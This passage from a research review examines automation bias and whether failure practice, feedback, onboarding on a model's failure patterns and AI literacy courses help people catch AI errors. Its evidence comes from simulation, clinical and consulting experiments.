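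*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports on the same 88 students, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It adds that students had to pass a 45-minute skills test before taking part. That may be one reason why only 20% of those without an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment. Both groups had heard a warning, and neither had seen the aid give a false diagnosis before. Results vary so widely between experiments on nearly the same task that an employer can't use any single percentage to predict how many errors failure practice would prevent.

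### Looking without seeing

Some students opened the readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. In the 2008 experiment, they made up about 20% of those who accepted the false diagnosis. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, they were the majority. In that experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, after 18 correct ones, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of those who followed it, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

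According to the log, students who caught the false diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, which may explain why they missed it.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, although the flow on their screen had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

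Many organisations treat a record that staff opened the source document or ticked a box as proof that they checked an AI output. These students would have passed that audit. A practice session could instead ask participants to state what the evidence showed before they accept the output, and score their answers. The experiments did not test this as training, but it would at least expose the problem.

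Students also skipped more checks when checking took more work. In the first experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could verify with two readings, and 91.1% for faults that also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. The drop was greatest with the most automated aid. A professional's check may involve a phone call or an hour in an archive, so the high rates in these experiments are probably a best case. Manzey and colleagues add that the simulations had only a few hours to produce effects that develop over months or years at work.

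### Feedback on a language model's advice

Students in the life-support simulation could usually tell when the aid had been wrong, because the alarm stayed on after a failed repair, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice never find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

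In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Participants read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, participants answered again and learned which answer was right. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with them. It persuaded 95% of those it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had always advised incorrectly.

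The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students and no feedback. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Four wrong answers in a row had no effect on whether people accepted the fifth.

In both experiments the fifth question was one that the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random this time. Among students who held a conversation with the adviser, these shares gave up their correct answer:

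| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, participants resisted an adviser far more often if they had seen it fail than if they had seen it succeed. The difference was not significant without feedback.

The top row is more worrying for employers. When the adviser had been right four times, participants who received feedback were more likely to accept its first wrong answer than those who did not. With at least 39 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the equivalent gap between the first two experiments was small (95% against 90%, with little room for a larger one). Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors, but the 67% suggests that good results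 can also raise it. Most AI systems at work are right most of the time, so feedback will mostly confirm that their advice was right. Such feedback may leave people less prepared for the first failure, unless the record they see includes some failures, as it did in the Berlin training.

The feedback also did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser's final answer was right for about half the participants and wrong for the rest. Across all three groups, participants accepted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, but the difference was not significant. Seeing the adviser fail repeatedly seems to have made people more willing to reject its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

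Participants did better on subjects where they already held firm views. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, it sometimes disagreed with participants who had answered confidently. It persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They could test its argument against what they already knew, which a record of past successes and failures does not let people do.

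### What people learn from errors they see

Seeing more errors makes people value a tool less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

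The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would value the chance at $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by six cents, while the expected prize fell by 20 cents. Participants seem to have adjusted in the right direction but by too little, though the comparison is rough because they now had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

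Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less for a tool that failed on easy diagrams than for one that failed on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and not significant. Bids measure how much people want to use a tool, and nobody in this experiment had to catch a wrong output. Still, the result suggests that people can notice how many errors a tool makes without concluding much from whether those errors were on easy or hard tasks.

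People often don't change their stated expectations of an AI after learning whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions about grammar, travel planning and images with an AI's help. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

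Some of the unchanged ratings are reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare people with a formula that treats their initial belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations. If someone starts at 80% and gives that belief the weight of ten observations, one more success should move them to 9/11, or about 82%, and one failure to 8/11, or about 73%. Few people would bother to move a slider by two points. Participants were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had expected, as a failure usually is with a trusted system. But an unchanged rating can reflect rounding, boredom or an unchanged belief, and the data don't show which.

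Changed ratings would not guarantee changed behaviour either. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as making errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they had followed both equally.

### Planting errors in live work

In most professions, people rarely find out quickly whether they were right. A loan takes years to go bad, and a missed tumour may be found at another hospital. An organisation can give faster feedback by planting errors, because it knows the right answer in advance and can tell the employee within seconds. In airport baggage screening, software has long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then told screeners whether they caught them. For professionals who review AI output, the equivalent would be an occasional false diagnosis or a deliberately suppressed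 alert.

The experiments suggest that the planted errors would have to include both wrong recommendations and silent omissions, since practice with one did not carry over to the other. Planting would also have to continue over time, because the Berlin studies followed people for only a couple of hours after a failure and did not test whether the benefit lasts. Feedback should cover correct outputs the employee rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, or it will reward employees simply for being suspicious.

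That last point matters more as the real system improves. Suppose a team reviews 200 AI outputs a day and two of them are wrong. Planting two more errors doubles the number the team sees, and people who see more errors tend to trust all of the system's outputs less. If the team's false rejection rate on real outputs rises by one percentage point, it rejects about two more correct outputs a day. Even if the team now catches both real errors where it used to catch neither, it makes about as many mistakes in total as before. Planting errors still makes sense where a missed error does much more harm than a false rejection.

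A hospital that plants a false result in a live record also needs a reliable way to remove it before anyone treats the patient, even if the employee being tested misses it. Running the same cases as a drill, away from live work, avoids this risk to patients. However, employees who know they are in a drill expect errors, so their performance may be a poor guide to how closely they check during routine work.

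## Teaching users where a model tends to fail: the onboarding experiments

Planted errors remind people that a system fails, but they don't necessarily show which real cases need checking. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggested that people may not work this out on their own. Several research groups have therefore identified a model's failure patterns in advance and taught them to users. This is a form of onboarding, a short course people take before they start working with a particular system. Unlike a general AI course, it is based on how one model has performed.

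Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Run the model on cases with known answers, and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Find groups of similar cases where the model is often wrong, and describe each group in words.
3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and let users practise it with feedback.
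4. Test the users.

Users gain nothing from an accurate description if they can't recognise the cases it covers, and a wrong description can make their decisions worse.

### Choosing examples to teach

An early version of this approach had users write the descriptions themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assumed that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. Someone who had seen an AI answer a soccer question wrongly would distrust it on questions that seemed similar enough, and would follow their existing habits on everything else.

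Their algorithm searches a set of solved cases for the example that would prevent the most mistakes if a person generalised from it correctly, and chooses how far the person should generalise. It adds that example to the lesson and repeats the search. In the strictest version, every case in the area around an example must call for the same decision, either to use the AI or to ignore it. If people learn as assumed, the chosen examples prevent at least 63% as many mistakes as the best possible set of the same size would.

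The researchers tested the method on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They had first examined a leading model but found only a few small areas where it failed, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

Fifty of the workers went through nine teaching examples. They answered each question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting cases and wrote down a rule. They then took a test in which they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. The AI was wrong on eight of the 15.

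The taught group scored 58.2 on a scale where 100 means every answer matches the correct one. An untaught group scored 57.6, even with the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right lessons. They scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the other 25, but people who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at answering questions.

Even the workers who wrote the right lessons often did not apply them. The AI was always right on its good topics, so a worker who handed over only questions on those topics would have scored close to 100 on the questions handed over. These 25 workers scored 53.4.

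### Writing the rules automatically

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software describe the patterns instead of asking users to do it. Their method needs records of how well people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. It places every case on a numerical map where similar cases lie close together, then searches for regions where people's habit of using or ignoring the AI causes the most avoidable errors. A region must be neither tiny nor huge, and the same decision should be right for most of its cases.

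A language model then compares 15 cases from inside the region with five from outside and writes a description. The software finds the outside case that fits this description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to account for both. One region, for example, contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, later descriptions mentioned the lack of traffic.

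For each region, the user first answers one case and learns whether they and the AI were right. The user then sees the region's description, advice on whether to use the AI there, accuracy figures and more cases. At the end, the user repeats any lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested these lessons on crowd workers in two tasks. In one, participants decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, with help from an object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test set, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Everyone who worked with the AI first received basic information about it, including its average accuracy.

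| Share of answers that were correct | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, no lessons but with advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Missed errors and false rejections both lower accuracy, so this was a net gain. Participants who had taken the lessons also chose the AI's answer more often than those who had not (25.5% against 16.5%), so the gain did not come from general suspicion of the AI.

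It is less clear that the written descriptions produced the gain. Another group practised with feedback but no descriptions, on examples chosen by a different method. That group scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group that had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. However, scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 people per group.

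The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations already made many of its weak answers easy to spot, since some included a note that the question could not be answered as written. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so many participants who rejected its advice had no better answer.

### Descriptions shown beside the case

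If the software recognises a failure pattern, users don't have to remember it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short notes on the AI's accuracy that appeared only beside the relevant cases. They recruited 225 crowd workers to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, some worked without an AI, some with an AI alone, and some with an AI and the notes.

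Each person saw 30 cases with simulated AI answers. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of them, 40% accurate on one group of five and 20% accurate on another. In the review task, for instance, the two groups of five were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

People with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people without an AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate alone. That comparison combines the benefits of the AI and the notes. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

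The notes were meant to help most in the six weak groups, two per task. They significantly improved accuracy over the AI alone in only one, which contained two similar species of woodpecker. For these birds, the AI's advice alone made people less accurate than those who worked without it, and adding the notes removed this harm. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues credit the notes with better error checking across all three tasks, but these results don't support so broad a claim.

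The review task shows how hard it can be to act on a correct warning. The task had only two possible answers, so someone who knew that the AI was 20% accurate on a group could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. But the notes made no significant difference in this task. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

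### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues reexamined the approach after the failure on exam questions, starting with whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching. They judge a pattern by two numbers:

**coverage = the pattern's wrong answers ÷ all the model's wrong answers**

**error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern**

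Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a pattern contains 60 of those cases, 30 of them wrong. Coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and the error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0. A user who checks those 60 outputs finds an average of one error in every two checks, compared with one in every ten when checking outputs at random. Finding errors with fewer checks is the main advantage of teaching users a pattern over giving them a general warning.

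Teaching a pattern with low coverage leaves out most errors, and teaching one with a low error ratio leads users to check many correct answers. Very high coverage can also mean that a pattern is too broad. A pattern such as "complex problem solving" might contain most of the errors, but it would also contain many correct answers and give users little idea of what to check.

The error ratio also shows when users should reject outputs without checking them. In the example, a user who rejects all 60 outputs catches 30 errors but also rejects 30 right answers. If each rejected right answer turns into a mistake, the total number of mistakes stays at 100. For a user who previously accepted everything, the condition for a net gain, e·Δh > (1 − e)·Δf, therefore reduces to an error ratio above 1. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false rejection, *k* times the error ratio must be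 above 1.

Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, which means the model is wrong in at least one of every three cases. At that minimum, users who follow a guideline not to use the model discard two right answers for each wrong one. The guideline helps only if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a discarded right answer. Telling users to verify these cases would usually be safer than telling them to avoid the model, since checking a right answer takes time but need not create a mistake.

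The researchers looked for patterns using MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each one tests. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had one, which covered 11.2%. These figures leave out one skill on which accuracy was zero, because its extreme error ratio would have distorted the comparison. If that score reflects a real weakness and not a fault in the questions, it would have been an easy pattern to teach.

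The researchers could find the patterns of failure because someone had already labelled every problem. Without labels, software has to find the patterns, and Stringham and colleagues tested four ways to do it. The simplest was to give a language model all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. A second language model rated how closely each description produced by the four methods matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used in 2023 never averaged more than 3.25.

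Descriptions that scored around 3 often left out something important, and those that scored lower could be misleading. For example, one known pattern concerned multiplying and dividing fractions, but a low-scoring description of it emphasised adding and subtracting them. A user who learned that description would check the wrong problems. Poor descriptions may therefore be another reason why the lessons on exam questions failed.

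### Predicting failures better

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the earlier study had measured the wrong outcome. Participants in that study had to answer the exam questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people only to say whether they would use the AI for a question, would not use it or were uncertain. They recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends because a pilot with crowd workers had produced too many careless or confused responses.

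They judged 20 questions, took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses using the descriptions from the 2023 study, and then judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting whether the model would be right. The average improvement was large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without a graduate background in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and those with one improved by 11.

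The experiment had no untaught group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. But the results by subject suggest that the lessons had an effect. The descriptions mentioned every exam subject that improved except business ethics (eight of nine), and none of the four that got worse.

| Exam subject | Correct predictions before lessons | Correct predictions after lessons |
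|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The worst result came from a lesson on the model's strengths. Participants learned that the model did well on sociology, and they seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. The model got the moral scenario questions wrong, but participants predicted failure on them 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. At work, this would be overreliance caused by the training.

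The reverse seems to have happened with machine learning and statistics. Participants remembered that the model was weak at quantitative calculation but misjudged which cases this covered. They applied the lesson to both subjects and became less willing to use the model where it would have been right.

On questions that matched none of the taught patterns, the share of expected responses rose from zero to 63%. The expected response appears to have been "uncertain", which participants could hardly have known before they learned the patterns, so part of the rise may reflect learning how the test worked. Across the 14 named exam subjects, the unweighted average improvement was about 10 points.

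### Why the answers may not improve

Someone who correctly distrusts an AI's answer still has to find a better one. If they stop using the AI for a certain kind of case, their accuracy on those cases changes from the AI's to their own. Suppose the AI is right half the time on those cases. A person who would be right 80% of the time alone gains 30 percentage points by ignoring it, but one who would be right 45% of the time loses five, even though both may understand the AI's weakness equally well.

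The crowd workers in the 2023 study answered only 52.8% of exam questions correctly on their own, so many of them were probably in the second position. Professionals can usually check a patient's records, read the original contract or ask a colleague. Knowing when to distrust the AI is therefore likely to be more useful at work than in an exam with no other sources. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that users who recognise a likely failure but can't do the task themselves remain an unsolved problem.

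Their study doesn't prove their suggestion that the choice of measure explains the different results. They tested doctoral students and friends, while Mozannar and colleagues tested crowd workers. They also didn't ask their participants to answer the questions, so nobody knows whether the people who predicted failures better would also have given better answers.

There is only weak evidence that software can prevent people from misapplying lessons by matching cases to patterns for them. On-screen advice did not significantly raise accuracy in either of the 2023 onboarding tasks, and on the exam questions, people who saw the advice without lessons scored about five points lower than those who had neither. The notes that Cabrera and colleagues tested helped mainly with woodpeckers.

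### Stronger models and frequent updates

All these experiments used models that are either simulated or now old. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind OpenAI's current models, and the traffic-light detector dates from 2015. The simulated models had much clearer weaknesses than most real ones, so their failure patterns were unusually easy to learn.

GPT-4o's single pattern on the mathematics problems would be quick to teach, but a user who learned it perfectly would get no warning of almost 89% of the model's errors on that set. As models improve, lessons like this may become shorter and less useful, though one comparison between two models cannot establish a trend. Lowering the threshold would reveal more patterns, but weaker ones. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time overall and 10% of the time on its worst group of cases. That group is five times as error-prone as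 the average, yet its error ratio is only 0.11. A user would check ten of the group's outputs, on average, to find one error. Rejecting them all unchecked would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than nine times as much harm as a false rejection.

Some failures don't depend on the topic. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, cites studies in which a model's accuracy changed when researchers reordered the same clinical information, and in which repeated runs on identical inputs gave different answers. For example, teaching a doctor that a model is weak on kidney disease would not help them anticipate either problem.

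Other failures depend on what the user types. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that doctors who share poor reasoning with a model can push it towards harmful advice, and it recommends different training for different models. With a model that tends to agree with the user, doctors should get its list of possible diagnoses before entering their own. With one that holds to its view, they should treat its answer as a separate second opinion. This training is untested, but if the advice is right, a habit that works with one model could be wrong for its replacement. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also calls for young pathologists to learn about AI's limits early, because they are the most vulnerable to automation bias.

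None of the onboarding experiments tested professionals in their own field. Cabrera and colleagues point out that experts might notice failures without help, or pay less attention to a description. Experts might also be better than students at recognising which cases a pattern covers, the step at which the lessons on exam questions failed.

Updating a model can make a good lesson harmful. Suppose the model in the earlier example improves, and its errors on the 60 cases in the pattern fall from 30 to three. Users who still reject all 60 answers would reject 57 right ones to catch three errors. The update may also have introduced a weakness elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that fixing one failure often caused unrelated ones. They propose sending users new descriptions with each new version of a model, but did not test whether people can replace an old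 lesson with a new one. Mozannar and colleagues also noted in 2021 that users' understanding has to change whenever the AI does, but kept their simulated AI fixed.

An organisation that teaches failure patterns would therefore have to rerun the first two stages after every significant update and withdraw any guideline that no longer holds. To do this, it must know which version produced each error. According to *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), ordinary patient-safety reports are not usually designed to record the model version, the input or the output. The paper proposes that hospitals review individual AI failures much as surgeons review complications and deaths. Such reviews could supply fresh cases for the lessons, provided that each hospital also kept a sample of the model's right answers. Without that sample, a hospital couldn't calculate an error ratio, so it couldn't tell whether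 a type of case goes wrong unusually often or is simply common.

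## General AI courses for professionals: physicians and consultants

General AI literacy courses should stay useful longer than lessons on failure patterns because they aren't tied to one model. The EU AI Act also has provisions on AI literacy.

*Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* sets out the reasoning behind these courses as a hypothesis. Students who know that a language model generates probable text, and that it can invent facts or repeat outdated ones, should be more likely to compare its answers with clinical guidelines and look for counterexamples, and less likely to judge an answer by how smooth, complete and confident it sounds.

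*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that education may not be enough, because false answers can read as plausibly as true ones. It cites an experiment in which Omar and colleagues put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 patient descriptions and gave them to six language models. On average, the models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their outputs, and prompts designed to prevent this cut the figure to 44%. The experiment tested models, not doctors, so it doesn't show how often a trained doctor would miss such an error. But it suggests that a course can improve two terms in the formula for final error: better prompts lower *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong, and better judgement raises *h*, the detection rate.

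### Physicians after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. To enter the study, physicians needed at least ten hours of structured teaching with hands-on practice (Find Trial, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*).

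Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their normal reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. A second score covered only the diagnosis the participant thought most likely.

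| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than simple subtraction gives.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the two sets of three cases were equally difficult, and the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the second group's average for top-choice diagnoses would have been about 62% on the flawed cases, 29 points below the group with error-free advice.

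Under the trial's scoring rules, as listed in MedPath, a top-choice diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and 0 if it was wrong. The reported scores are spread almost as widely as they would be if every answer had earned either 18 or 0, so partial credit must have been rare. The scores therefore suggest that physicians got the diagnosis wrong in nearly four out of ten cases with flawed advice, compared with about one in ten with correct advice.

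The estimate would be inaccurate if the researchers had planted the errors in the harder cases, or if physicians who spotted an error went on to distrust correct advice in other cases. The overall averages don't separate these false rejections from missed errors. Half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were wrong, so a physician who noticed one error had good reason to check the other recommendations. The same physician might be less alert at work, where errors are rarer.

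### No untrained physicians and no group without AI

All 44 physicians had taken a course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped, if at all. They correctly diagnosed 62% of the cases with flawed AI advice, but untrained physicians might have done just as well or much worse. The trial does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still make many more mistakes when the advice is wrong.

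Patel, writing in the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*, concludes from the study that automation bias "isn't an education problem", because physicians' scores fell even though they had received AI literacy training. That conclusion needs a comparison with untrained physicians. Patel also attributes the 14-point difference to "AI exposure", although both groups had access to AI advice.

As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so the gap combines harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. If physicians without AI would have diagnosed 75% of the flawed cases correctly, about 13 points of the estimated 29-point gap would be harm and the other 16 would be lost help. If they would have diagnosed only 62% correctly, the wrong advice would have done no harm compared with having no AI. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the system needs to know how much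 of the gap is harm.

### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, have objected to the trial's conclusion, arguing that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. For example, a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter can also mislead a physician. To isolate an effect of AI, the trial would have needed another group that received the same wrong recommendations from a person or a textbook.

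According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Veeva, the researchers treat a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. The objection is to this inference. It is supported by the experiment Sánchez reviewed, in which the same wrong advice was attributed to either an AI or a human expert.

Part of the disagreement is about what automation bias means. If it means trusting a machine more than one would trust a person, the trial doesn't demonstrate it. The term can also mean only that people follow a system's output without checking it, which doesn't require a comparison with how readily they would follow a colleague. The scores are only indirect evidence of that, because a physician who checked the recommendation carefully and still found it convincing would lose the same marks as one who never checked.

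If it makes little difference whether advice comes from an AI system or a colleague, practice in checking any proposed diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results may help physicians more than an explanation of how language models work. AI still deserves particular attention because it can offer a recommendation on every case, while a colleague advises only on some.

### Consultants with a short overview

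A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, compared trained and untrained consultants. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran it with more than 750 participants, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank. The AI was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

About half the consultants worked on a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. If a consultant simply pasted the instructions and material into GPT-4, it would recommend the wrong brand.

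One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short training overview. According to BCG's account, the overview covered how to prompt GPT-4 and the technology's limitations. The published results for the 373 consultants on this task were as follows.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
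| Coherence of the written argument, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both AI groups did significantly worse than the group without AI. The BCG Henderson Institute's figure of 23% worse is the drop for the two AI groups combined, as a proportion of the score without AI, whereas the table gives drops in percentage points.

The trained group scored almost 11 points lower than the group that had GPT-4 without training. The evidence that the overview did harm is fairly weak, although BCG describes the trained group's result as considerably worse. A gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the overview had no effect (p = 0.082), and adjusting for consultants' earlier performance and experience with AI barely changes the result. If the groups were about the same size, the plausible effect ranges from roughly 22 points worse to one point better. The overview may therefore have done harm,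 and it is unlikely to have helped much on this task.

The BCG Henderson Institute also overstates the result when it says that participants who were warned about wrong answers "did not challenge its output". Sixty per cent of the trained group recommended the right brand, so they must have rejected a wrong answer from GPT-4, got a better one by rephrasing the question, or solved the problem themselves.

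### How training might increase reliance

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people on this task would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Completion times are consistent with this. Consultants who had the overview finished nearly five minutes sooner than those who had only GPT-4, and this difference is much less likely to be due to chance than the difference in accuracy. Learning how to prompt may have made them feel more competent with the tool, and so less inclined to read the interviews themselves. However, better prompts could also have saved them time, so the times alone don't prove that they checked less.

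The other half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4 well. The work of consultants who had the overview scored about 1.5 points higher in quality than that of the group without AI, compared with 1.3 points higher for those who had only GPT-4. The overview group therefore did slightly better than the GPT-4-only group where the AI is strong and worse where it is weak, as one would expect if the overview made people rely on the AI more in general. In signal detection terms, this would be a shift in response bias towards acceptance, the opposite of what a warning aims for. This explanation is a guess, because the differences between the two AI groups are small.

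Alternatively, the overview may have changed the answers consultants received. They wrote their own prompts, so a consultant who learned to give GPT-4 all the material at once may have received the wrong recommendation more often than one who asked narrower questions. The trained group could then have scored lower without being worse at spotting errors. The researchers counted correct recommendations, which depend on both *e* and *h*, so these results don't show either group's detection rate.

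The trial in Pakistan avoided this problem because the researchers prepared the recommendations in advance. But this meant the physicians could gain little from the part of their course that taught prompting. A course may look less useful in an experiment with fixed advice than it would at work, where people can ask the AI follow-up questions or request the evidence for an answer.

The graders did not know which brand was the right answer, and they scored coherence only on how clear and persuasive the argument was. Among consultants who recommended the wrong brand, those who had used AI scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than those who had not. A manager who read one of these AI-assisted memos without going back to the interviews would be less likely to notice the error. If the firm judged its training by the quality of the finished memos, it would conclude that the overview had worked,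 because the trained group's memos were the most coherent.

### Other evidence on training

The consultant experiment compared people with and without training. It is the only one of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated that tests a training course. They classify the training as prompt engineering and list the experiment as measuring reliance, not verification. Only six of the 18 studies examined verification.

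Qazi's group ran an earlier trial with 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* asks whether training leads to better diagnoses when physicians have access to a language model. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the trial tested the effect of giving trained doctors ChatGPT-4o in addition to standard resources. Because it included no untrained doctors, it could not show whether the training helped. The group's later trial of a nudge to reduce automation bias also recruited only AI-trained physicians.

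Comparing separate trials doesn't show whether training helps physicians detect AI errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning in one earlier trial, and that other work suggests larger benefits when AI support comes with literacy training. Such trials can differ in the model, cases, country and physicians' experience as well as in the training. A newer model could produce the same improvement without any course. A larger average benefit could also come just from physicians following good advice more often, rather than from catching more errors.

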